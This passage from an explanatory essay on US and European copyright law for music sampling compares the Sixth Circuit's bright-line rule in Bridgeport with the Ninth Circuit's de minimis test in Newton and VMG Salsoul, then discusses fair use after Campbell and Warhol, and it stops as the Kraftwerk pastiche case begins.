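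Both are right that knowledge doesn't make trivial copying worse. But it does make a strict rule easier to obey, since samplers always know whether they have sampled a recording. This is true only of the person who made the sample. N.W.A. sampled the chord, while No Limit Films, the defendant, used a finished song. A film company or someone who buys a beat may not know that the music contains a sample, and the rule applies to them too.

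The third reason was that a sample takes something of value. The judges inferred this from the producer's decision to sample, which they thought must have saved money, improved the new record, or both. They called sampling "a physical taking rather than an intellectual one", because the sampler uses the sounds themselves. Patry replied that the value of the copied part has never been the test for infringement, though it can matter when a court later considers fair use. The judges' argument would also apply to every quotation, since people only quote what they find useful.

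*Sound Recordings: "Get a License or Do Not Sample"* (2005), a case note in a Tulane University law journal, gives a better version of the argument. Whoever made the original recording had to rent a studio, hire musicians and pay a producer. The sampler avoids those costs, and should pay for the benefit even if nobody recognises the result. On this view, the rule is meant to stop people profiting from somebody else's work for free, and that purpose covers the "100 Miles" sample.

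This argument is the most convincing defence of the result, but it supports a narrower right than the one the judges recognised. If the wrong is saving money at the owner's expense, paying a fee puts it right. But an exclusive right also lets the owner refuse a licence and keep the new record off the market. Earlier in the opinion, the judges had praised the compulsory licence for songs because it lets creators earn money from their work without preventing everybody else from using it.

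### Whether the cost of replaying a riff caps the price

The judges didn't expect the rule to stifle creativity in any significant way, partly because they expected licences to stay affordable. They argued that an owner can't charge more than it would cost to record the same sound again. Their footnote to this claim quotes a 1992 article urging samplers to get licences and predicting that both sides will make money, but the footnote contains no prices.

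The argument works if a new recording is as good as the old one. Suppose a sample is worth $15,000 to a producer and a guitarist could replay the part for $2,000. If the imitation is also worth $15,000, nobody will pay more than $2,000 for the licence. But if the imitation is worth only $6,000, because listeners want the sound of that particular record, the producer gains only $4,000 by replaying it. Buying the licence is then the better choice at any price below $11,000, more than five times the cost of the guitarist.

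So the price limit works best for anonymous sounds, such as a chord that nobody recognises after N.W.A. has lowered its pitch and surrounded it with other instruments. The *de minimis* test would have allowed those samples without a licence anyway. For a famous voice or drum break, the cost of a replay may have little effect on the price. The *Harvard Law Review* comment that Cronin quotes makes the related point about creativity that a rap track made from samples, unlike a concerto, "does not exist independently of the sounds used to create it".

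As the judges acknowledged in another footnote, an imitator still has to clear the composition. This matters when related companies control both copyrights, as Bridgeport and Westbound did. If the borrowed part is long enough to need a licence for the composition, the publisher can refuse one and remove the alternative that was supposed to keep the label's price down. A musician with little money may not be able to afford either option. The Tulane note, though otherwise sympathetic to the ruling, concludes that it mostly hurts artists who haven't yet earned enough to buy licences, since those who can buy them can probably also pay for a replay.

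The judges' optimism has some historical support. The Sugarhill Gang's early rap hit "Rapper's Delight" used the music of Chic's "Good Times". Schietinger writes in *Bridgeport Music, Inc. v. Dimension Films* (2005) that the group hired a band to replay it because the technology of the time couldn't sample the song well enough. The new rule would not have stopped that record. But replaying one groove is much easier than recreating DJ Shadow's 1996 album *Endtroducing*, which, Schietinger writes, contains thousands of samples.

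### Hundreds of samples, judged one at a time

The judges complained of the "mental, musicological, and technological gymnastics" that the older test required. They praised Judge Higgins for managing it in this case, but pointed out that he had hundreds of others, each with different samples from different songs. Kaplow's theory favours a rule in this situation.

They insisted, however, that they were not trying to save judges' time. They meant to save the music industry money, because buying a licence seemed cheaper than fighting a lawsuit. This is close to circular as a reason for the rule, because legal fees make licences cheaper than trials even where the law doesn't require a licence.

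The plaintiffs had also caused much of the burden themselves. Judge Higgins found that they had flooded the court with hastily prepared paperwork and had sued without distinguishing between defendants. He ordered Bridgeport, Southfield and Nine Records to pay No Limit $41,813.30 in fees and costs, after halving the fees because he considered Westbound's claim reasonable. The appeal judges upheld the award in the same opinion that revived Westbound's claim. In another Bridgeport case, Judge Gilman wrote that the publishers conceded that their claims against 20 defendants were weak, but only after both sides had spent significant time and money.

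A simpler test for sampling would not have prevented those costs. In the "100 Miles" case, the parties also had to argue about who owned the copyrights, whether an oral licence existed and what the 1998 agreement covered. The new rule removed the need to compare the two recordings, but it did not settle these other questions. Westbound still had to prove in the trial court that it owned the recording.

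### What the judges left open

The judges in *Bridgeport* were more cautious than their rule's reputation for being absolute suggests. They wanted "something approximating a bright-line test", and not necessarily one that fitted every case. They confined the ruling to digital samples of copyrighted recordings, citing their limited knowledge of the technology, and left it to others to extend it to other kinds of sampling.

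They also declined to decide whether copying a single note would infringe. They noted in a footnote that the Copyright Act defines a sound recording as a fixation of "a series" of sounds, which suggests that one note might be too little. Patry saw no basis in their reasoning for excusing one note if three infringe. He has a point, since a single sampled note is as deliberate and as useful to the producer as three. If courts did excuse it, they would have to decide how many sounds make a series, and the rule would then include a small threshold test.

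Fair use also remained available as a defence, and the judges expressed no opinion on how it would apply. Judge Higgins had not needed to consider it, because he had found no infringement. Any case that reaches the question of fair use is subject to the uncertainty that the rule was meant to remove.

The judges knew that they were announcing a new rule, so they said it should play no part in deciding whether infringement was wilful if the case was already in court or arose from earlier events. A finding of wilfulness can greatly increase damages. The rule could still make people liable for samples they had already used, and the RIAA had objected to this in its brief, which the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *RIAA demands less copyright protection* (2004) quotes. The labels said that for more than a decade they had bought licences "when appropriate" and otherwise relied on the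 *de minimis* and fair use principles, and that they now faced "retroactive liability" for samples they had thought were legal.

The judges wrote that owners of recordings favoured their interpretation, but the owners' main trade body had sided with the defendant in its brief. The judges did acknowledge that record companies were divided, because "today's sampler is tomorrow's samplee". A label with a large catalogue collects money when others sample its records, but it also has to pay for the samples on the records it releases. Patry expected that labels in the Sixth Circuit would have to search their old releases for samples they might now need to pay for, and perhaps adopt very restrictive policies for new releases.

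Owners had ignored or failed to notice many samples in the past, and the judges thought some artists and companies would probably keep sampling without a licence and "take their chances". They also mentioned recordings from before 1972 as a large source of material, since federal copyright did not cover them until 2018. They suggested that the industry could agree on guidelines and a fixed schedule of fees.

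Finally, they invited the record industry to ask Congress for a different rule if this was not what Congress had intended, or would intend now. They thought Congress was better placed to settle such a technically and commercially complicated question because it can investigate and hold hearings, while a court sees only "the tip of the iceberg".

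## The de minimis test: copying too small to count

The Sixth Circuit had invited Congress to write a different rule, but by 2016 Congress had not done so. That year the Ninth Circuit became the second federal appeals court to decide whether trivial sampling of a recording infringes copyright, and held that it does not. The court applied the test it already used for songs, under which copying is *de minimis* only if an average audience would not recognise the appropriation.

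The wording comes from *Fisher v. Dees*, a 1986 case about a parody. The defendants had turned the 1950s standard "When Sunny Gets Blue" into "When Sonny Sniffs Glue", using six of its 38 bars. They argued that this was too little to count, but the court disagreed because listeners could easily recognise the song, as they must for a parody to work. The defendants won anyway, on fair use. Because the *de minimis* test protects only borrowing that listeners don't notice, a musician who wants the borrowing to be noticed has to rely on fair use.

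### Six seconds of flute

The court's main precedent on sampling was the Ninth Circuit's *Newton v. Diamond* (2004). James Newton, a jazz flautist, composed "Choir" in 1978. He recorded it in 1981 and licensed the recording to the label ECM for $5,000, but kept the rights to the composition. In 1992 the rap group Beastie Boys paid ECM $1,000 to sample the recording in "Pass the Mic". They took the opening six seconds, in which Newton sings three notes (C, D flat, C) while holding a C on the flute. They looped the sample, which plays more than forty times across several versions of the song. The group did not license the composition, and Newton sued in 2000.

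Since the group had a licence for the recording, the judges had to ignore anything found only in it. Newton's experts praised the way he brought out the flute's higher overtones, changed its tone with his breath and slid between the sung notes. None of that was in the score, so Chief Judge Schroeder considered only what Newton had written down. The three-note figure occurs once in the composition and takes up about 2% of the recording. The Beastie Boys' expert called it "common, trite, and generic". Schroeder concluded that an average audience would not discern Newton's hand as a composer, rather than his talent as a performer.

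Newton lost on summary judgment, which lets a judge end a claim before trial if no reasonable jury could decide it the other way. Judge Graber dissented because she thought a jury could. One of Newton's experts had testified that the combination of singing and playing was part of the score and appeared nowhere else in written music. On that evidence, she wrote, a listener might recognise the passage even if a middle school orchestra's flautist played it. Short passages can be recognisable, such as the four-note opening melody of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. The three judges agreed on the test and heard the same six seconds, but they disagreed about whether a reasonable jury could find for Newton.

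### A quarter-second of horns

Twelve years later Judge Graber wrote the majority opinion in *VMG Salsoul*, and this time she saw no need for a jury. The producer Shep Pettibone had recorded "Love Break" in the early 1980s and made "Vogue" with Madonna in 1990. VMG Salsoul, which claimed both copyrights in "Love Break", first accused him of sampling its strings, vocals, congas and horns, but later reduced the claim to one horn hit, a four-note chord lasting 0.23 seconds. "Love Break" contains the chord 27 times as a single hit and 23 times as a double. The radio version of "Vogue" has five horn hits in nearly five minutes, and a longer version has six.

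Nobody established that Pettibone had sampled anything. Tony Shimkin, who said he had been Pettibone's assistant, swore that he was in the room when Pettibone told an engineer to add sounds from "Love Break". But VMG had hired Shimkin before suing, and Pettibone and others testified that Shimkin was not there. On summary judgment, judges must assume that the losing side's evidence is true, so the court assumed that the sampling had happened and asked whether the copying was too small to count.

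The *de minimis* test therefore made a trial over Shimkin's memory unnecessary. Under the Sixth Circuit's rule, the recording claim would have depended on that dispute. Judge Graber cited this in a footnote as a reason to doubt that a bright line is always easy to enforce. A producer knows whether a sound is a sample, but a court may have to decide 25 years later from conflicting testimony.

Judge Graber considered the two copyrights separately. For the composition, she compared the written notes and found much less copying than in Newton's case. Pettibone had used only a single chord and one bar containing two chords and some rests. All three judges agreed that the composition claim failed. For the recording, she considered how the musicians had played. The plaintiff's own evidence showed that Pettibone had altered the chord heavily and covered it with other instruments. She listened to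 both records and concluded that no reasonable juror could find that an average audience would recognise the source.

Judge Graber found support in a mistake by VMG's main expert. The expert first reported that Pettibone had sampled both a single and a double horn hit. After the parties found the original studio tracks of "Vogue", where he could hear the horns alone, he decided that Pettibone had sampled one single hit and built the double from it. Judge Graber reasoned that if a trained musician listening for samples got this wrong, an average audience would not do better. The mistake is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the test concerns which record was sampled, and the expert never changed his mind about that. But he had been hired to compare the two songs, so his success in connecting them doesn't show that other people would.

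The flute case and the "Vogue" case treated the new song differently, which makes results hard to predict. Chief Judge Schroeder measured the flute sample's importance against the old work and called its looping in "Pass the Mic" irrelevant. Otherwise, she explained, people could copy large parts of a work and escape liability by burying them under new material. Judge Graber did count how rarely the horns occur in "Vogue", and contrasted this with the dozens of repetitions in "Pass the Mic", although the horn hit recurs in "Love Break". She reasoned that Chief Judge Schroeder's approach was for exact or nearly exact copies, and Pettibone had altered the chord. A producer now has to work out whether a sample is altered enough before knowing which song to measure it against.

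### The argument about the statute

VMG also argued that sampling a recording always infringes, as the Sixth Circuit had held in *Bridgeport*. Judge Graber replied that American courts had excused trivial copying since the mid-1800s. She knew of no decision refusing to do so except *Bridgeport* and the trial court rulings that followed it. She wrote that the exception exists because copyright protects the money artists can earn from the public's liking for their work. If the public doesn't recognise what the copier took, the copier has not benefited from the artist's expression.

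That purpose is narrower than stopping people from saving studio costs at an owner's expense. Judge Graber rejected the wider purpose by citing *Feist*, a 1991 case in which the Supreme Court refused to protect the labour of compiling a telephone directory. Copyright protects original expression, and the money or labour spent producing it doesn't extend that protection.

She then turned to the word "entirely" in Section 114(b), from which the Sixth Circuit had drawn its rule. The section establishes that a recording copyright does not extend to a record made entirely of new sounds. It doesn't follow that the copyright extends to every record containing a sampled sound. Logicians call this mistake inferring the inverse. If it has rained, the grass is not dry, but the grass may also be wet without rain because someone watered the lawn.

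Her reading also gives "entirely" a meaning. A record is automatically safe only if it contains no copied sound. If it contains some, the ordinary law of infringement applies, including its exception for trivial copying.

Judge Graber relied on a 1976 House of Representatives report to show what Congress meant. According to the report, infringement takes place whenever someone reproduces "all or any substantial portion of the actual sounds". She took "substantial" to show that Congress expected the usual exception to apply. This is good evidence, but it depends on the kind of inference she had just criticised. If the sentence is read as strictly as she read the statute, it means that substantial copying infringes, but it doesn't settle whether trivial copying does. Her argument works only if "substantial" would otherwise be pointless, and the Sixth Circuit had said much the same about "entirely".

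The Sixth Circuit had also called sampling a physical taking. Judge Graber answered that someone can take part of a photograph in the same way, by cutting it from one digital image and pasting it into another. She noted that courts apply the *de minimis* exception to photographs. In *Sandoval v. New Line Cinema* (1998), for example, an appeals court excused a film company that had used a photographer's pictures on a set. Graber added that even if recordings were different, Congress would have had to write a different rule for them. She also left the Sixth Circuit's practical arguments about enforcement and prices to Congress, though she doubted that amateur musicians could always afford licences.

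### "You can't just take it"

Judge Silverman, who dissented on the recording claim, treated the recording as its owner's property. He thought that in any other context people would call the copying theft, and that taking only a little is no defence to theft. Anyone who wants horns can buy a licence or hire horn players.

The comparison with theft is not very convincing. Someone who steals a little money leaves the owner with less, whereas a sampler leaves the recording as it was. The owner may lose a licence fee, but is entitled to one only if the law requires a licence, which was the question the judges had to decide.

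His reply on the statute is better. Section 106 already gives the owner an exclusive right to copy the recording, and Section 114(b) only marks its limits. On this view, the right doesn't have to be inferred from the exception for imitations, because it existed before that exception, which doesn't cover copied sounds. The majority answers, as Proskauer does, that other copyright owners have the same right and it has never covered trivial copying. Judge Silverman pointed out that the statute doesn't mention a *de minimis* exception for recordings, but Judge Graber thought Congress would have said so if it had wanted to abolish one. Her view seems more likely, since the statute doesn't mention the exception for other works either, and Judge Silverman did not discuss the House report.

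He also noticed that the comparison with photographs is imperfect. Viewers of the film in *Sandoval* couldn't make out what the pictures showed, but listeners can hear the horns in "Vogue" even if they can't identify the source, and he wrote that the horn hit "does its job". In a New York University journal note, Tauber describes a separate disagreement about borrowed works that the audience can't perceive. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, treats the copying of a whole picture as *de minimis* if the new work obscures it enough. Tauber finds the legal basis for this weak and suggests asking whether the use is trivial, but still sides with the Ninth Circuit on sampling.

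One of Judge Silverman's two further reasons for leaving *Bridgeport* alone was that Congress had done so for eleven years, despite the Sixth Circuit's open invitation to change the law. He admitted that this was not conclusive, "but it's not chopped liver either". The majority cited a Supreme Court ruling that congressional silence carries almost no weight even when it follows the Supreme Court's own decisions, so silence after a regional court's decision should carry even less.

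His other reason was predictability. He objected that the majority's "fuzzy approach" would require a "factual and largely visceral inquiry" into every sample. He also thought it wrong for protection to differ across the country, especially since *Bridgeport* had governed Nashville for over a decade without disaster. The majority conceded that a split between courts is particularly troublesome in copyright, but thought that avoiding one would mean always following whichever court ruled first. Some scholars side with the dissent, including Kubik (2018) in *Rejecting the De Minimis Defense to Infringement of Sound Recording Copyrights*.

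### Why the winners lost their legal fees

All three judges agreed that the trial court had been wrong to make VMG pay the defendants' legal fees. A judge deciding whether to award fees considers how completely the winner won, whether the claim was frivolous, what motivated it, whether it was reasonable, and whether an award would usefully compensate or deter. The trial judge had found VMG's claim unreasonable because the company should have known how heavily critics had attacked *Bridgeport*.

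Judge Graber cancelled the award because VMG had relied on the only appeals court to have decided the question. The trial judge had also called the claim unreasonable because it depended on disputed facts and on which witnesses to believe. Judge Graber rejected that reason too, since a claim with enough evidence to reach a jury might succeed there. She sent the fee question back to the trial court and left each side to pay its own appeal costs.

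The disagreement between the courts therefore hurt both sides. VMG spent years on a theory that would have given it a good case in Nashville, and lost. Madonna and her co-defendants won on every question of infringement but still could not count on recovering their legal fees. Other defendants may face the same difficulty in circuits that have not decided the question. Because each position has been adopted by one appeals court, the loser can usually argue that its own was reasonable. Reasonableness is only one consideration, so a winner may still recover fees, but a musician deciding whether to sample without a licence can't count on it.

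### Whose ears count

The average audience is hypothetical. If the test were taken literally and depended on what real listeners recognise, obscure musicians would have almost no protection against samplers. Hardly anyone who bought a Beastie Boys album in 1992 can have known "Choir", and people can't recognise a record they have never heard. A producer could therefore copy minutes of an obscure record and pass the test, but fail it by copying two seconds of a famous one.

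Courts avoid this result by listening to the two works together. In practice, they ask whether someone who had heard the original would recognise it in the new record. This test doesn't settle how well the listener must know the original. Judge Higgins had allowed for a juror who knew George Clinton's music, while Judge Graber referred to a general audience. A funk collector and a casual radio listener could easily give different answers about the same guitar riff.

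Another objection is that judges decide what audiences would hear by listening for themselves. Judges know which sounds are in dispute and have read the experts' reports, so they are more likely than real listeners to notice a sample. A sample they can't recognise is therefore probably hard for audiences to recognise too. The risk of error is greater when judges dismiss a sample as ordinary, as the majority did with Newton's three notes, because that depends on musical judgement as well as hearing. Sending every case to a jury would meet the objection, but then a defendant could win only after paying for a trial.

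A sample's length is a poor guide to the outcome. Fernandez points out that riffs, horn stabs and vocal exclamations can be highly identifiable even when short. Six seconds of Newton's composition were too little to count, but a single shout by a famous singer might be enough. The law firm Venable (2016) found uneven results in trial courts that had declined to follow *Bridgeport*. In *Saregama v. Mosley* the court excused a snippet of about a second, but in *Pryor v. Warner/Chappell* the court thought an audience might recognise a short sample.

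Defenders of the test can answer that precedents make it clearer over time. Judge Graber used the flute case as a benchmark, and later judges can use the horn case the same way. In California, very short, heavily altered samples are now fairly safe, while long, unaltered ones clearly are not. Cases in between remain uncertain, but that is true of many useful standards. The more serious weakness is that the answer can come years late. "Vogue" came out in 1990, and the people who made it didn't learn that the horn hit was lawful until the appeals court ruled in 2016.

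Two Ninth Circuit judges have criticised a closely related test even more sharply than Judge Silverman did. Under its "intrinsic test" for copying in general, the court asks whether an ordinary observer would find two works similar in their "total concept and feel". In January 2026 a panel used this test to uphold a jury's verdict that a tattoo was not substantially similar to the photograph of Miles Davis that the tattooist had traced. Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit’s Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026) reports that Judge Wardlaw called the test "virtually devoid of analysis" and Judge Johnstone called it "standardless". They complained that a photographer who loses before a jury has almost no ground for appeal, because nobody can show that the jury's feeling about the two works was legally wrong.

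In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026) and ordered a rehearing by a larger group of judges. Experts quoted in *US Ninth Circuit en banc review could reshape copyright intrinsic test* (Robertson, 2026) thought the judges might change or abandon the intrinsic test. This could affect sampling, because Chief Judge Schroeder had explained the *de minimis* test as a reflection of the general test, with the same ordinary listener. But the judges could also replace the comparison of "concept and feel" and keep the exception for trivial copying, which is far older than the intrinsic test.

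### Four samples under both tests

The table below applies both tests to the samples from the three cases and to an invented sample, a ten-second loop that most listeners would recognise at once. It leaves out fair use.

| Sample | Copyright in dispute | Sixth Circuit | Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-second Funkadelic riff in "100 Miles and Runnin'" | Recording | Infringes without a licence | Probably lawful, since the trial judge found it unrecognisable |
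| 0.23-second horn hit in "Vogue" | Recording and composition | Recording: infringes if the sampling happened. Composition: probably lawful | Lawful under both copyrights |
| Six-second flute passage in "Pass the Mic" | Composition only, because the group had licensed the recording | Recording: lawful because licensed. Composition: an ordinary comparison, probably with the same result | Lawful |
| Ten-second recognisable loop (invented) | Recording | Infringes without a licence | Infringes without a licence |

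By paying ECM $1,000, the Beastie Boys avoided a copyright claim over the recording in the flute case, which they were more likely to lose than the claim over the composition. A recording claim would have let the judges consider the overtones and breath control they had to ignore, which were the most distinctive things about the sample. The Ninth Circuit might well have found that an audience would recognise them.

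The two tests give the same result for the ten-second loop, and would for most samples that made a record famous. They differ only over samples that listeners wouldn't recognise, which are also the ones owners are least likely to notice without help. VMG had a witness who said he had seen the sampling happen, and owners can now use software that searches a record for copied audio. Better detection makes the Sixth Circuit's rule stricter in practice, because it exposes samples that no listener would have found. It matters much less in the Ninth Circuit, where finding the copied sound doesn't prove that an audience would recognise it.

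### Where the split stands

Most trial courts not bound by *Bridgeport* had rejected it before the Ninth Circuit did. Judge Graber listed rulings from Florida, California and a New York state court, along with a Louisiana ruling that found it "far from clear" that the rule should apply. One New Jersey court had stated the rule without discussing it. She used the list to argue that the courts were already deeply divided.

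The Seventh Circuit came close to addressing this question in October 2025. Eddie Richardson had made a hip-hop beat at sixteen and put it online, and months later he thought he heard it in a hit by the rapper French Montana. IP Update's *Ain’t worried about local rules* (2025) explains that because Richardson had registered a copyright in his recording but not in the composition, he had to prove that the rapper had copied the actual sounds, and he had no evidence of that.

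The judges could therefore decide the case without saying how much copying is too much. They cited the Sixth and Ninth Circuits' approaches without choosing between them. Atilla-Aydın (2025), in *Same beat, different rights*, regretted this but thought their language implied that a sampler must take more than just any part to infringe, though the language is at most a hint. The court also upheld the decision not to award French Montana his legal fees, although it normally presumes that winners should get them. The trial judge had found Richardson's claims neither frivolous nor unreasonable, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Richardson v. Kharbouch* (2025).

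A trial court in the Central District of California dealt with a similar problem of proof in *Artist Revenue Advocates v. Kanye Omari West* (2026). The plaintiff owned the recording of an instrumental called "MSD PT2", which Ye, formerly Kanye West, had used while developing his song "Hurricane". The plaintiff's own expert found that the album version replayed the music instead of sampling it, and a software search for the original audio found nothing. The judge dismissed the recording claim for the album version but let it continue for earlier versions, including one that Ye had played at a public listening event. She did not need to decide whether any copying was *de minimis*. Even in the Ninth Circuit, a court considers whether audiences would recognise the copying only after the plaintiff has evidence of copied sound.

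As of 2026, the Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement (Musicologize, *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone*). It may wait a long time for a suitable case. Most sampling disputes settle, according to Soocher's *Recent Court Decisions In Music Sampling Litigations* (2026), and a settled case gives an appeals court no reason to choose between the two tests.

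## Balancing tests for samples: fair use in the United States and pastiche in Europe

The *de minimis* test does not help a producer who wants listeners to recognise a sample. In the United States, the producer has to buy a licence or rely on fair use. In much of Europe, the alternative to a licence is the pastiche exception, which the European Union's highest court first defined in April 2026.

### The four factors in "Pretty Woman"

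The leading American case on fair use in music, *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), concerned a parody. In 1989 the rap group 2 Live Crew wrote a crude version of Roy Orbison's 1964 hit "Oh, Pretty Woman", in which the woman becomes hairy, bald and unfaithful. The group's manager offered the publisher, Acuff-Rose, credit and a fee. Acuff-Rose refused, the group released the song anyway, and the publisher sued over the copyright in the composition.

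The trial judge found fair use. The Sixth Circuit reversed him, partly because it presumed that commercial uses are unfair. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that presumption. Justice Souter wrote that the fair use analysis "is not to be simplified with bright-line rules" and that courts must weigh the four factors in the statute together.

Souter judged the purpose of the new use by whether the new song merely replaces the old one or adds something with "a further purpose or different character". Lawyers call the second kind of use transformative, and the more transformative it is, the less its commercial nature counts against it. A parody has a good claim because it has to borrow from the song it mocks. Using a song to mock something else gives a musician a weaker claim, since satire "can stand on its own two feet".

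The nature of the original work made little difference. Creative works get more protection than factual ones, but parodists, like samplers, nearly always copy creative works. The amount taken was harder to judge. 2 Live Crew had copied the opening line and the famous bass riff, arguably the heart of the song, but a parody has to take enough for listeners to recognize its target. Souter left it to the lower courts to decide whether the group had repeated the riff too often.

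The Supreme Court distinguished two ways a parody can reduce the original song's earnings. Suppose "Oh, Pretty Woman" earns $10,000 a year, then only $6,000 because the parody makes people find it ridiculous. Copyright law doesn't count that loss, just as it doesn't count the damage from a savage review. But if people buy the parody instead of the original, or instead of a rap version that Acuff-Rose might have licensed, the loss does count. Neither side had produced evidence about the market for rap versions, so the Court sent the case back, and the parties settled without a final ruling that the parody was fair use.

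Souter also addressed the manager's letter, explaining in a footnote that a fair use needs no permission, so asking for it and being refused doesn't count against the user. Three years earlier, Judge Duffy had treated Biz Markie's request for permission as close to a confession. After *Campbell*, a sampler can at least ask for a licence without giving up the defence.

### Drake and the jazz organist

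Samplers had to wait much longer for a clear win. In 1982 the jazz organist Jimmy Smith recorded "Jimmy Smith Rap", about a minute of talk in which he declares that jazz is the only real music that will last. Drake opened "Pound Cake/Paris Morton Music 2", a 2013 track with Jay-Z, with about 35 seconds of it, edited so that Smith predicts that "only real music" will last, whatever its style. Drake's side had licensed the recording but not the composition, as the Beastie Boys had when they sampled James Newton's flute. Smith's estate sued and said it would have refused a licence because Smith did not care for hip-hop.

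In *Estate of Smith v. Cash Money* (2017), the New York district judge William Pauley ruled without a trial that Drake's "Pound Cake" made fair use of a spoken track from an old jazz album. According to the extracts in UVA Library's *Fair Use Week Day 3*, he thought that Drake had turned a "brazen dismissal of all non-jazz music" into a statement about real music "with no qualifiers", and that Drake's purpose was "sharply different" from Smith's. He considered the amount Drake used reasonable for that purpose and saw no sign that anybody would buy "Pound Cake" as a substitute for the original track.

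The Second Circuit agreed in 2020. Its judges described "Pound Cake" as a criticism of Smith's "jazz-elitism" and noted that the estate had shown no active market for the track. But they ruled by summary order, a short decision that doesn't bind later courts. And because Drake's side had paid to use the recording, both courts applied fair use only to Smith's words. So although this is the best-known fair use victory for a sample, neither court decided whether anyone may copy the sounds on a record without a licence.

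UVA Library pairs the case with *Oyewole v. Ora*, about the phrase "party and bullshit". A founder of the Last Poets had used it in a 1968 poem to scold people who were not preparing for the revolution. The Notorious B.I.G. and later the pop singer Rita Ora used it to celebrate partying. A New York court found both uses fair because they reversed the poem's message. (Ora sings the phrase herself, so she borrowed words and not a recording.)

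Both cases involved speech, which probably explains the results. Judges are used to comparing arguments, so once they hear the old and new works as opposing statements, they can easily explain what the new one adds. A new song can't contradict a bass line, and UVA Library warns that a court may decide a musical sample gives listeners the same thing in both songs, a good hook or beat.

### What *Warhol* changed

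The Supreme Court made that outcome more likely in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 for the right to base one illustration on her portrait of Prince. The artist, Andy Warhol, made a series. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed another picture from the series to the magazine's publisher for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing.

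The only question before the Supreme Court was the purpose of the use, and the Court ruled 7–2 for Goldsmith. Justice Sotomayor explained that the foundation and Goldsmith had sold their pictures for the same purpose, to illustrate magazine articles about Prince. When the purposes are that close and the use is commercial, the copier needs some further reason for copying, and a new style or meaning is not enough. If it were, film companies could adapt novels without paying, since every adaptation adds new expression. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that the majority had given almost no weight to Warhol's creative contribution.

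Drake's case would probably survive, because he changed Smith's own claim and so had a reason to use Smith's words. Ora's is more doubtful, because her song has a different message from the poem but doesn't seem to comment on it, and after *Warhol* a different message counts for less on its own. A producer who loops a funk riff because it sounds good has the weakest case. The new record and the one it samples are both sold as music for people to enjoy, and the new one doesn't criticise the original.

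*Warhol* also requires courts to judge each use separately, which can help musicians in the studio. In 2020 a federal judge in California had already ruled that Nicki Minaj's private experiments with a Tracy Chapman song, before she asked for a licence, were fair use. Chapman refused the licence, the track reached a radio DJ, and Minaj later paid $450,000 to settle the claim over its distribution. That case concerned an interpolation, but a producer who tries out a sample before clearing it could make the same argument.

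How *Warhol* applies to a musical sample on a released record is still uncertain. French Montana and Ye won recent rulings because evidence of copied sound was missing, so neither court needed to decide whether the use was fair.

### Why so few samplers rely on fair use

Fair use is a defence, so the musician has to prove it, usually after paying for lawyers and experts. A licence is often cheaper, even for a musician with a good argument. The best arguments are also limited to the minority of samplers who want to comment on the source, since most just like how it sounds.

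Even a court that accepts the artistic argument may reject the defence. In *Bridgeport Music v. UMG Recordings* (2009), the Sixth Circuit, which had also decided the "100 Miles" case, considered an R&B song that borrowed the "bow wow wow" refrain and other vocal elements of George Clinton's "Atomic Dog". The record company called this a tribute. The judges agreed that the new song was transformative because its theme, mood and tone were different, but they upheld the jury's verdict for Bridgeport. The song was commercial, the borrowed parts were distinctive, and Bridgeport stood to lose licence income if others could do the same. After *Warhol*, a court might not even accept that a different mood and tone make a song transformative.

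The reasoning about licence income is partly circular. If nobody pays for one-bar loops, an owner whose record is sampled loses no fee, which favours fair use. If cautious labels start paying $2,000 a loop to avoid lawsuits, the next owner can point to a market and claim to have lost $2,000. Earlier samplers' caution then weakens the defence for later ones, even though the law hasn't changed. Schuster, Mitchell and Brown (2019), in *Sampling Increases Music Sales*, blame this process for the state of fair use in sampling, and trace the market to labels that relied on questionable court rulings.

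### Whether sampling harms sales

Schuster and colleagues also tested the factual assumption that sampling harms the market for the old song. They identified songs sampled by the hits in *Billboard*'s year-end charts for 2006 to 2015 and examined how sales of the older songs changed after the new records came out. Sales rose, and the increases tended to be larger when the sample included lyrics from the original or ran throughout the new song.

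They report the rise as significant at the 99.99% level, meaning that if sampling had no effect on sales, chance alone would produce a result this strong about once in 10,000 tries. The significance level doesn't measure how much sales rose.

The findings fit the idea that a sample works as advertising. A listener who can't hear the source has no reason to look for it, so a recognisable vocal should sell more copies of the old record than a buried drum hit. The findings also show a conflict between two fair use factors, the amount taken and the effect on the market. A producer who takes more and uses it throughout has a weaker case on the amount taken, but may help the owner's sales more.

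The study is strong evidence against the claim that a hit record usually replaces the song it samples. It is weaker evidence about sampling in general, because it covers only samples in hits. An obscure track has few listeners, so it can't bring the original song many sales or take many away. Most of the samples in the study were probably licensed, so the owners of the original songs may have earned a fee as well as the extra sales.

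Fair use would remove the licence fee. If a sample brings an owner 3,000 extra downloads worth 70 cents each, and a licence would have cost $10,000 (all invented figures), the owner gains $2,100 in sales, which is $7,900 less than the lost fee. In *Campbell*, Justice Souter had anticipated the argument that a sample advertises the original. He cited the example of a film producer who takes an unknown composer's song and makes it a hit, and agreed that the composer's good luck would not make the copying fair.

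Schuster and colleagues reply that courts shouldn't give the licence market so much weight, because mistaken rulings created it. This argument is persuasive for tiny, disguised samples, which might need no licence if every court applied the *de minimis* test. It is less persuasive for the recognisable samples that sell the most records, because no American court of appeals has exempted them from licensing, and a market for them would probably exist anyway.

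One proposal is a limited presumption that sampling is fair use. This would help musicians who can't afford a long defence, because the copyright owner would have to produce evidence first. But the Supreme Court rejected a presumption against commercial users because fair use requires a judgement on each case, so judges would find it hard to adopt one in favour of samplers. Congress could create one by amending the statute.

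### Two seconds of Kraftwerk

In 1997 the producers Moses Pelham and Martin Haas copied about two seconds of a rhythm from "Metall auf Metall", a 1977 track by the German electronic band Kraftwerk. They slowed it down, shifted its accents and looped it under "Nur mir" by the rapper Sabrina Setlur. Two founders of Kraftwerk sued, and the dispute has lasted since 1999 (Klassen-Rock, *Metall auf Metall*, 2026). The trial court in Hamburg ruled for the band in 2004.

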